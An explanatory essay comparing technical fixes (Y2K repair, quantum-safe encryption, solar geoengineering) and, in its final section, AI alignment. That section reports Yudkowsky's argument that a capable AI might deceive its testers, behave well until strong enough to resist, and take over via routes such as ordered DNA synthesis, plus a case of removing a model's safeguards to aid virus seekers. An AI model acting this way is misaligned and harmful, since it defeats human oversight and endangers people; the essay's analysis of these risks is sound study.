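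Defenders of the repair dispute the comparison with Italy. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports that the £1.6 million often given as the Italian government's spending covered only the running costs of its coordinating body. Banks and manufacturers in different countries used much of the same software, so a supplier's repair helped customers everywhere. Multinational companies also fixed the systems in their foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to prepare. Countries that began late could use cheaper tools and concentrate on the few kinds of equipment that others had found faulty. Some just set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

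The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin points out that this is a weak explanation for Italy. The Cooperation Center tried to account for such differences by adjusting each country's spending for its number of automated systems, but its index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Such a large gap in spending, with such similar results, suggests that the richer countries overspent, even if late starters paid much lower prices.

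Quiggin asks why Australia did not also wait and copy others. But somebody had to test the equipment first, and the countries that depended most on computers had the most to lose by waiting. His case is stronger for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, vehicles and factory machines. In early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail, but by the end of the year testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001 per cent. Meanwhile, suppliers had persuaded some customers to replace equipment that contained no clock.

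Fear of blame encouraged this kind of waste. Managers could face a lawsuit if they did too little and something broke, but if they did too much and nothing happened, they could credit the repairs. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits are more common, spent so heavily. He also argues that predictions of collapse made expensive official programmes look moderate, and made people who favoured fixing systems only after they failed look like extremists on the other side.

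The evidence supports early repair of financial and administrative software, where Chrysler's experiment and the failures of the 1990s showed real faults. Wrong ages and payments can also go unnoticed, as in Sheffield, so waiting for a visible failure would have been risky. The attempt to certify nearly every device was much harder to justify. No one can say what share of the money was wasted, because neither the American nor the Australian government properly compared costs and benefits afterwards.

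### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention can look like a false alarm. If people fix a problem in time, the public sees only the expense and that nothing went wrong. Koskinen met this reaction within weeks of the date change. In an interview with the Office of International Information Programs (2000), he said the quiet transition showed that the work had succeeded, not that the problem had been minor.

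The small number of serious computer failures on 1 January 2000 could mean that the repairs worked or that the problem was minor. To find out which, a government needs evidence from before the repairs, or from places that made none. It could leave some systems unrepaired where failure would do no harm and record what happens, or publish the faults that engineers find in testing. The Y2K programmes produced a great deal of this evidence, but companies kept much of it private for legal and commercial reasons.

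### Encryption and the quantum computer

Governments and companies are now fixing another weakness in much of the world's software, its reliance on public-key cryptography that quantum computers could break. When someone visits a bank's website, this cryptography lets their computer and the bank's agree on a secret key without any earlier contact. It also provides digital signatures, which prove that a message or a software update is genuine. One common system, RSA, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given number of about 617 digits. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could find them quickly.

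No such machine is known to exist. But an intelligence service can copy encrypted messages now and read them once it has one, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Data is in danger if:

x + y > z

Encrypted data is at risk if the number of years it must stay secret, plus the number of years needed to replace the encryption, is greater than the number of years until a suitable quantum computer exists. A health service that needs seven years to change its systems and must protect records for 25 years is already late if such a computer is less than 32 years away. New encryption cannot protect a copy that somebody has already stolen, so the loss of those records cannot be corrected later.

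Most of the fix already exists. In August 2024, after an eight-year public competition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for encryption and digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. They rely on mathematical problems that no known quantum method solves efficiently, and they run on ordinary computers. The work therefore has what Sarewitz and Nelson call a standardised technical core.

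The new mathematics has had less testing than the old. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate that had reached the competition's fourth round, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST has since chosen a further method as a backup. Many browsers now combine old and new encryption so that an attacker would have to break both, which makes it much safer to start early.

### Deadlines without a date

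Y2K had what Koskinen called an "immutable deadline", but officials have had to set their own deadlines for the move to quantum-safe encryption. A NIST draft of November 2024 would discourage the most common forms of the old public-key methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. The US National Security Agency requires most new equipment for national security systems to support the new methods from January 2027. Britain wants organisations to finish their inventories and plans by 2028, their most urgent changes by 2031 and everything else by 2035. The European Union's timetable is similar, with national work starting by the end of 2026 and high-risk systems changed by the end of 2030. The White House estimated in 2024 that the change would cost federal agencies $7.1 billion by 2035, not counting national security systems.

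These dates may be too late. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking RSA would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google, who had worked on the earlier estimate, reduced that estimate to fewer than a million. In March 2026 Google researchers calculated that fewer than 500,000 could break elliptic-curve cryptography, another widely used system, in minutes. A group from Caltech and the company Oratomic suggested that a slower machine whose qubits are single atoms might need as few as 10,000. Google set a 2029 target for its own move to quantum-safe encryption.

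All these figures are calculations about machines that nobody has built, and they assume that engineers can control errors on a scale they have not yet demonstrated. In 2025, Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked the experimental record by reproducing published quantum factoring results with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog. Their criticism had merit, because researchers had chosen numbers that were unusually easy to factor. But small demonstrations are a poor guide to when quantum computers will break encryption, because a machine that can correct its own errors could move from trivial numbers to those used in encryption fairly quickly.

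Adoption of quantum-safe encryption has been fast where a few companies control the software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in April 2026 that over 65 per cent of the human traffic it received used it. Most of those users had only updated a browser. Digital signatures have changed much more slowly, and so have factory controllers, payment terminals and other equipment whose owners seldom update it. Those owners face the same tedious inventory that organisations carried out in the 1990s to prepare for the year 2000 problem.

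Organizations moving to quantum-safe encryption will also get less feedback than those that dealt with the year 2000 problem. A payroll program that failed in January 2000 soon drew complaints, but a government that learned to read its rivals' old messages would have good reason to keep that secret.

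## Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

Reflecting sunlight would offset some of the effects of global warming but leave its cause in place, whereas quantum-safe encryption removes a fault in software. Researchers call this solar geoengineering or solar radiation modification, and interest in it has grown as governments have fallen behind on their climate targets. By 2025 the Earth was 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, and current emissions would bring warming to about 2°C by 2050, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing for the British Parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology.

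Most research concerns stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would turn into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter sunlight. Sulphur from chimneys and ships already does this lower down. Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, estimates that this pollution offsets around 0.5°C of warming. It falls out of the air within days or weeks, whereas droplets in the stratosphere typically last 12 to 18 months, so each tonne of sulphur there cools the planet far more.

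Volcanoes provide the best evidence that the method would work. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw some 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about 0.5°C for a year or two. Rainfall over land declined sharply, and the droplets that formed from the gas sped up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone. A programme that released the same amount every year would have a larger effect than a single eruption, because the oceans would have time to cool as well.

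In model simulations, each degree of cooling takes roughly 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. No existing aircraft can carry heavy loads to the altitude required, so operators would need a new fleet. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* estimates about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. That is far less than the cost of replacing fossil fuels, but it excludes the cost of any harm the programme might do.

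Reflecting sunlight would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, where it would continue to make the oceans more acidic. The climate would not return to its earlier state, because reflecting sunlight changes rainfall as well as temperature. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the geopolitics of geoengineering, notes that models give conflicting results on whether some regions would become wetter or drier.

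### Termination shock

If the flights stopped, the droplets would soon disappear while the carbon dioxide remained. The amount left after t years is roughly:

M(t) = M₀e^(−t/τ)

If droplets stay in the stratosphere for 15 months on average, about 45 per cent of the material is left one year after the flights stop, and 9 per cent after three years. Warming that the programme had held back for decades would then arrive within a few years, an effect researchers call termination shock.

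Francisco Estrada of the National Autonomous University of Mexico has modelled the economic damage from warming with and without a programme to reflect sunlight. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Il termination shock può aggravare i danni climatici* reports his median estimate that unchecked emissions would cause 4.5°C of warming by 2100. A hypothetical programme that began in 2020 would limit warming to about 2.8°C and halve the damage. If the programme ended suddenly, however, the damage could be greater than if it had never started, because people and ecosystems would have so little time to adapt.

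Under those emissions, Estrada found that the programme would be worthwhile only if the chance of interruption in any year were a small fraction of one per cent, or if the operators wound it down over more than 15 years. If countries cut emissions deeply, the programme would have much less warming to mask. They could then survive an interruption that would otherwise be disastrous, and the programme would be worthwhile even with a 10 per cent chance of interruption every year. Over a century, a 0.3 per cent annual chance adds up to 26 per cent, while a 10 per cent annual chance makes an interruption almost certain.

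Cutting emissions requires action by nearly every large economy, whereas one rich country could keep the aircraft flying. Estrada therefore goes a little too far in arguing that governments able to cooperate well enough to run the programme safely could probably cut emissions instead.

In 2018 Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that termination shock is less likely than people assume. The droplets would linger for months, several countries could keep spare aircraft, and rising temperatures would give anyone who noticed them a strong reason to resume spraying. This argument is convincing for accidents and local disasters, but less so for a long war between the countries that own the aircraft, or for a political quarrel in which one side blames the programme for a drought.

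### The case for research

Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, brought the idea into mainstream science in 2006. He pointed out that governments were rightly cleaning up sulphur pollution because it kills people, but that cleaner air would expose the warming the pollution had hidden. Adding one or two million tonnes of sulphur a year to the stratosphere could replace the lost cooling. Crutzen would have preferred large cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, but he called the hope that governments would make them "a pious wish".

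David Keith of the University of Chicago, who has studied the subject for decades, made a stronger claim in September 2026. He said researchers had every incentive to find fundamental problems and had found "no showstoppers". *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) also reports that he meant relatively small amounts of cooling, balanced between the hemispheres, and that he acknowledged "legitimate concerns about governance". Balance matters because injecting particles only in the north could cause drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, according to a 2013 modelling study by Jim Haywood and colleagues.

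Harvard's Salata Institute (2024) agrees that models consistently show lower climate risks with moderate use than without it. But the evidence comes mainly from models, as the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* points out. Dakota Gruener, whose organisation Reflective promotes research in the field, discussed with Roberts a factor-of-two disagreement about the basic physics of the droplets. An uncertainty of that size would hardly rule out the method, but it could mean using twice as much sulphur, with more side effects. Keith thinks the field now needs a trusted assessment of existing science more than new science. Such an assessment would help, but it could not find a process that every model leaves out, as the ozone models left one out before 1985.

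The expectation of catastrophe has helped to make the subject respectable. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day meeting in Reykjavik on deliberately intervening in the climate. Joshua Elliott, whose programme at the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy organised it, said in Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) that the world had "blown past every possible reasonable threshold" for the existing approach to work.

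Ted Nordhaus, an American environmental writer who used to support geoengineering research, draws the opposite lesson. In *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, published in Breakthrough Journal, he warns that climate catastrophism could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" if it leads people to tamper with the atmosphere. His argument is stronger against rapid, large-scale use than against research, since a government that panicked in the 2040s and used the method would do better if it already understood the effects.

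### The proposal for non-use

In January 2022 Frank Biermann of Utrecht University and other scholars proposed an International Non-Use Agreement, which hundreds of researchers have signed. Governments that joined would promise to:

- give no public money for developing the technology
- allow no outdoor experiments
- grant no patents
- never deploy it
- oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies

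They could still fund ordinary climate research.

The signatories' main objection is political. They think a few powerful countries would control the planet's temperature, and that no existing institution could give poorer countries a fair say. In *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, Möller and Young similarly criticise plans that assume a century of cooperation and lasting institutions. This objection is difficult to answer for deployment, since countries could not even agree on two proposed resolutions about solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly.

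The argument for a ban is weaker when applied to research. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG) warns that prohibiting research could push it into private, unaccountable settings and leave governments without evidence. A complete non-use agreement would also cover private experiments, but if only cautious countries signed it, companies could work elsewhere.

### Do people relax when they hear about it?

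Opponents also warn of moral hazard, the risk that people who expect a remedy will do less to cut emissions. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, trace this suspicion through American environmentalism, from the fear of nuclear fallout and Rachel Carson's attack on the idea of controlling nature to the debate over geoengineering. Weinberg anticipated the objection in his 1966 speech, in which a social engineer calls a technologist "downright immoral" for offering desalinated water to people who ought to use less.

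Wagner and Zizzamia think the term "moral hazard" often fits badly. In insurance, one party protects another, who then takes more risks, but a person who chooses both the protection and the risk is only adjusting their own behaviour. They also argue that moral hazard is too flexible an objection to be a good guide to policy. They use the term "inverse moral hazard" for the possibility that news of such an extreme remedy might convince people that climate change is serious.

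Most experiments on the public support Wagner and Zizzamia. In 2016 Christine Merk and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 650 people in Germany could pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had learned about stratospheric injection paid more than the others, apparently because the idea frightened them. Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England and found that reading about geoengineering made them slightly more concerned about climate change.

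The most careful test is probably a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo. They gave 2,284 Americans information about geoengineering, climate change in general or an unrelated subject, and measured donations to climate charities, clicks on petitions and support for a carbon tax. The differences between the groups were small enough to rule out any large effect.

All three studies tested ordinary people shortly after they had read a text. Critics worry more about ministers, legislators and oil companies, who have more to gain from delay. Nobody has tested them in this way. Talbot Andrews and colleagues came slightly closer to doing so with a game in which one player, the "policymaker", could use geoengineering while the "citizens" paid to prevent a disaster. The citizens kept paying even when the policymaker used it. The policymakers wrongly expected them to stop, and so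 avoided a tool that would have helped everyone.

Using an economic model, Johannes Emmerling and Massimo Tavoni found in 2018 that the best policy includes fewer emission cuts as geoengineering becomes more likely to work. The difference is small until success becomes quite likely, because a planner who cuts too little cannot easily recover if the technology fails. Real governments might be less careful. The evidence justifies dropping the claim that merely discussing geoengineering makes the public complacent, but there is little evidence about what governments would do once they had a working fleet.

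### Small experiments and private money

Keith helped lead Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), which would have released at most about two kilograms of particles from a balloon and measured how they spread and reacted. In 2021 the team planned to test its equipment over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected that nobody had consulted them, and Swedish environmental groups joined the protest. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

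The amount of material was trivial, so the dispute was mainly about permission and where the research might lead. An earlier British project had planned to spray water from a balloon, but its leaders cancelled the test in 2012 after a patent application raised a conflict of interest. Wake Smith, who studies how to deliver the particles, said in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) that the number of scientific field experiments on the method in the stratosphere "stands at zero".

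Britain has since become a major public funder. Parallel Parliament's *Geoengineering* gives a minister's account of the £56.8 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds risky research. ARIA has set up an independent oversight committee of international experts, and field trials must pass an independent assessment of their risks and impacts.

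ARIA is supporting five small outdoor experiments. Three concern marine cloud brightening, which would use sea salt or electric charge to make low clouds more reflective, and one would thicken Arctic sea ice. The fifth is the only one on stratospheric injection. A Cambridge-led team plans to send milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere by balloon, expose the dust to the conditions there and bring it back without releasing any.

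Private companies have acted under fewer constraints. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, raised $60 million in 2025 and had raised $75 million in total by March 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Climate interventions program factsheet*. Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025) says Stardust plans to patent a new particle and sell the technology to governments, which would presumably build the aircraft and decide whether to use them. Geoengineering Monitor, which is run by a campaign group, says in *Geoengineering the stratosphere* that the $60 million is for outdoor experiments.

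A new particle might do less harm to ozone than sulphur. But only sulphur has been tested on a large scale, through volcanic eruptions, and *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) says all the alternatives involve greater scientific uncertainty. Stardust's investors would profit from a decision to deploy, which makes the company a poor judge of whether its particle is safe. Independent scientists could check its results if it published them in full, though a company seeking patents can have reasons to delay publication.

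Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up, has released sulphur dioxide from 213 balloons and sells "cooling credits". The amounts are too small to affect the climate measurably, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, but the Mexican government responded to launches in Mexico by announcing a ban.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) describes how many US states have also considered bans or strict rules. Tennessee passed the first ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Offenders in Florida can face prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Some supporters of these laws believe the false theory that aircraft already spray chemicals in secret. State bans can stop a university from launching a balloon, but they don't apply over the open ocean or in other countries.

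The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology puts worldwide research funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it public. Commercial and philanthropic sources provided more than $60 million in 2025. The briefing's contributors were concerned that no binding international agreement deals specifically with this research, although existing laws may cover particular substances, places or effects. In Britain, for example, a release might need an environmental permit. The parties to the UN biodiversity convention agreed in 2010 to hold off on geoengineering except for small scientific studies, but the decision is not binding, and the United States does not belong to the convention.

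### Can governments try it in steps?

Small experiments can show how droplets form and grow, whether a nozzle works and how particles react with ozone, but not what a programme would do to the climate. The parliamentary briefing describes small releases of a kilogram to a tonne and intermediate ones of up to 1,000 tonnes. If 10 million tonnes a year cools the planet by 1°C, 1,000 tonnes a year would cool it by about 0.0001°C.

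Average world temperature naturally varies by about 0.1°C from year to year. A rough formula for the number of years, n, that researchers would need both before and after the start of a programme to detect its cooling is:

n = 8(σ / ΔT)²

To detect a cooling of 0.1°C against natural variation, researchers would need about eight years of data from before the releases began and eight from after, with operators releasing about a million tonnes of material every year. Detecting 0.05°C would take 32 years of data on each side. These figures are optimistic because they ignore background warming and the slow response of the oceans. Rainfall in a single region varies much more than global temperature, so people might argue for decades about whether the programme had caused a failed monsoon.

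A trial large enough to answer the main questions would already be a deployment. No one could confine a large trial to one country. Ocean Visions' *State of Approach* explains that aerosols spread around the globe, even when aircraft release them near the poles.

Supporters of a gradual approach accept this and propose to test the method by deploying it. In 2015 Keith and Douglas MacMartin suggested offsetting only half the growth in warming at first and adjusting the amount as evidence came in. This is sensible at low levels, because the droplets fall out of the atmosphere within a few years and stopping would cause only a small rebound in temperature. But because the droplets are so short-lived, stopping would be dangerous once the programme offsets a degree or more of warming. Governments could therefore stop most safely in the early years, when they would know least about regional side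 effects.

### Who could act alone?

Early writers worried that a billionaire or a small island state might start cooling the planet alone. Recent work makes this look unlikely. "The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100" finds that individuals and small states could not come close to affording a programme with a substantial effect, though Horton and colleagues think the largest corporations might be able to. An operator would also need aircraft, bases and protection from governments that want to stop it. The Salata Institute's *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, which summarises Horton and colleagues' paper, says that only the United States and China could carry out a large programme over other countries' objections. The institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, published in November 2026, also finds that rogue players are unlikely to take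 control.

Smith and Gernot Wagner's study, described in Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?*, considered a programme that grew from about 4,000 flights in its first year to 60,000 in its fifteenth. No government, let alone a billionaire, could hide that many flights. This is reassuring about billionaires but not about great powers. If Washington or Beijing went ahead, other governments could protest, impose sanctions or threaten force, but no court or international body could order it to stop.

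The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (October 2026) examines how such a decision might come about. The report, which ARIA partly funded, sets out four scenarios for 2036, drawing on work with more than 250 policymakers, scientists and citizens and a separate assessment by 22 experts. All four assume that emissions have stayed close to their present path. Across the scenarios, the cost of living, self-defence, international rivalry and alliances based on shared values influence decisions more than climate science does.

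The scenarios are for testing policies and do not estimate how likely any outcome is. The experts' most useful recommendation is independent monitoring that can show who is releasing what, because a country needs that information whether or not it supports the method. They also concluded that a defensible programme would need faster emission cuts and a credible way to end it. Estrada's results support both conditions, but a government that began cooling the planet to gain an advantage over a rival might reject them.

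## Artificial intelligence and the hope of solving alignment

Supporters of solar geoengineering mostly present it as temporary relief. Some AI researchers have hoped for much more from alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. They are concerned with superintelligence, a system that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. People might be unable to correct such a system or turn it off if it pursued the wrong goals, but it could help them with many of their other problems if it reliably pursued the right ones.

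Some people see solving alignment as a decisive technical fix for the risks of AI. Most alignment work has smaller aims, such as training a chatbot to admit when it does not know something. Companies can measure that progress in existing products, but it is weaker evidence about future systems.

### From Friendly AI to a four-year plan

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the institute now called MIRI. He wanted to build a superintelligence but soon concluded that a careless design could be fatal. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he described how a machine might stay benevolent as it improved itself. In 2004 he proposed that such a machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He hoped a small team would build a friendly superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one.

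MIRI later focused on the mathematics of how such a machine could reason and keep its goals. In 2020 Nate Soares, then its director, wrote that the research programme it had begun three years earlier had largely failed. By then, companies were building the leading systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and understood little about how these systems worked inside.

In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was forming a team to solve the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence in four years. The company promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Its existing methods relied on people judging an AI system's answers and would stop working once people could no longer tell good answers from bad ones. The team therefore planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment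 research as a person, then run it on a huge scale. It would check its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its tests detected them.

The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that about six people familiar with the team said it never received close to the promised share. Executives repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. One person said nobody had told the team whether the computing power would be spread evenly over four years or come mostly in the fourth. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and later joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's leaders replied that they would put more weight on testing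 the models they were developing.

The plan ended too early to show whether anyone could solve alignment in four years, but it showed that a company may be reluctant to fund safety research that needs the same chips as its products.

### The one-shot argument

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave the best-known argument that developers must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, usually a system that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. His argument has five main premises:

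1. AI systems can become far more capable than people, perhaps quickly.
2. A system that capable could defeat humanity if their goals conflicted.
3. Nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone.
4. Developers therefore have to train a system while it is too weak to be dangerous, and its good behaviour has to survive when it becomes much more capable.
5. Several groups will reach the dangerous level within a few years of one another, so a careful developer cannot simply wait.

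If all five are true, researchers must solve alignment on the first try and in limited time. Yudkowsky thought they could solve it if they had a century and unlimited attempts. He said he would accept a system powerful enough to end the danger if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

He cited AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, to show how fast a machine can overtake people. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games quickly, whereas science often requires slow experiments. The physicist Michael Nielsen accepts this in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), although he still expects superintelligence to speed up science greatly.

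In Yudkowsky's example of how a machine could win, it emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins, then persuades someone to mix the results into the first of a series of microscopic machines. Nobody has shown that such machines would work, but the premise that an AI system could win does not depend on them, because it might also design a disease or gradually take control of essential infrastructure. The premise is still an extrapolation, as was the Chicago scientists' forecast of an arms race.

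The most technical premise concerns training. Developers train a model by encouraging good outputs and discouraging bad ones, so they can only correct mistakes that they survive. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked, including deceiving the people who test it. It might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop. Yudkowsky guessed, without any measurement, that deception would appear about midway through the order in which such problems emerge, so half of them would appear only later. He accepted that researchers could provoke some problems early in weaker systems, but this would help only if they guessed which problems to look for and their solutions carried over to stronger systems.

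The main disagreement is whether smaller failures will come first and teach developers how to prevent the fatal one. If they do, alignment is not a one-shot problem. Yudkowsky expects the worst problems to look different from the ones developers have already fixed. Many of his critics expect capabilities to rise gradually, with many visible failures along the way.

He guessed that five other groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. A cautious leader that built only a weak, safe system would therefore achieve little. He concluded that the leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, though he said he was illustrating the scale and not recommending it. Even a successful pivotal act would impose one group's decision on the whole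 world. Governments that saw a company getting close to carrying one out would have good reason to stop it by force.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt

*AGI Ruin* also described an alternative to this race. Yudkowsky wrote that an agreement among the leading developers would only postpone disaster unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. In March 2023, he called for roughly such a halt in *Time* magazine. MIRI said in January 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would prioritize influencing policy and the public.

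In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed an international ban on developing superintelligence. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They still thought a technical solution might exist, but they wanted a halt because they no longer believed anyone would find it before a company built something dangerous.

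The proposal resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, with chips in place of uranium. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, which helps inspectors. But millions of chips are already in use, and better software keeps reducing the number needed to train a given system, so the limit would have to tighten over time. A halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. Someone who accepts all five premises can easily justify that delay, but doubting even one makes it much harder to justify.

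### Would an obedient AI be safe?

Nielsen thinks people focus too much on whether an AI system escapes control, and that how much power it gives its users matters more. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could help a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. He worries about "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a few people with ordinary education could follow cheaply to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. The idea is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis".

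The danger is hard to remove because useful and harmful knowledge are so closely related. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it was "unreasonable to expect a novel cure-all" for the dangers of technology. Von Neumann hoped instead for "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

In 2025 Nielsen went further and argued that much alignment research could make matters worse. It makes AI systems more useful and easier to sell, which attracts money for building stronger ones. It also does little to contain dangerous knowledge, because other people can remove a model's safeguards or train a model without them. He cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose group spent a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen would like people who care about safety to put more effort into laws, institutions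 and social norms.

An aligned system could in principle refuse to develop technologies that society cannot handle, and could help design vaccines and other defences. That would protect people only if its owners wanted those refusals and no rival offered a similar system without them.

Defenders of alignment research also reply that a solution to alignment could last, while institutions may only delay the risk. They argue that technical progress accumulates because a published method remains available even if the researchers' employer loses interest. Institutional gains may not accumulate, because laws and treaties need continuing support. Arms control can lapse after decades of work, as New START shows.

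This is a fair reason to keep funding technical research, but alignment methods may not accumulate so neatly. *AGI Ruin* itself warns that a problem developers have suppressed in one system may return in a more capable one. Some institutions have also grown stronger over time, as the ozone treaty did. A published method helps only if companies keep using it when it slows them down.

### AI as a normal technology

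Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that the world faces one decisive moment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity. Factory owners took about 40 years to gain much from electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons, even if the models improve quickly. Hospitals, banks and regulators would then have time to notice failures and respond.

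They also doubt that alignment alone can make an AI system safe. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud, so email filters and bank checks are also needed to prevent fraud. They recommend resilience, which means strengthening such defences and limiting what any system can do without approval. They think restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same faults.

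Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would be useful even if the two are wrong about the pace of change. Better computer security, for example, helps against criminals as well as AI systems. But slow adoption offers less protection against an accident inside an AI company, which can use its newest model as soon as training ends. If that model helps build its successor, the company may move much faster than the hospitals and banks they have in mind.

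### Did the warnings start the race?

The writer Ben Landau-Taylor argued in 2025 that people who warned about superintelligence had inspired the laboratories that now compete to build it. There is good evidence for this. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared what Google might do with AI, and several people who thought OpenAI was not careful enough left to start Anthropic. Szilard had similarly helped build the atomic bomb because he feared that someone else would build one.

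It is less clear how much the warnings changed the outcome. Faster chips and the success of neural networks would probably have drawn Google and other large companies into the field anyway. The warnings may have had more effect on how early the laboratories started and who led them.

Landau-Taylor also argued that delay gains little unless somebody has a plan for using the time. This is a serious objection to an open-ended pause. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using one to enhance human intelligence until people are better able to solve alignment, but that could take a very long time. A shorter delay needs a less ambitious plan. For example, companies could use a few months to fix known security weaknesses, and governments could use them to train inspectors.

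### Can AI systems do the research?

Research on OpenAI's idea of an automated alignment researcher continued after the team that proposed it was disbanded. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment in which its Claude models looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the idea on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and made-up facts.

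For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small, openly available model. Each copy read earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate monitor checked the code. Each method was then used to train the model for about 30 minutes on one powerful chip. The copies could not use answers from a stronger model as training data, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

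Three to five public tests measured each problem. The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.5 to 0.9 would have closed 80 per cent of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the test results using a geometric mean, so a method that did very well on two tests but made no improvement on a third scored zero.

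The automated researchers improved the models on all ten problems and closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also worked on a test that the automated researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team had asked 28 experienced people to propose methods for seven of the problems, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. On average, the automated search passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Running one automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

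Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's summary makes the advantage look larger than it was. It reports that automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and people only 20 per cent, but the figure for people is the average of their proposals. The summary also reports that Claude's best method performed 20 per cent better than the best human one.

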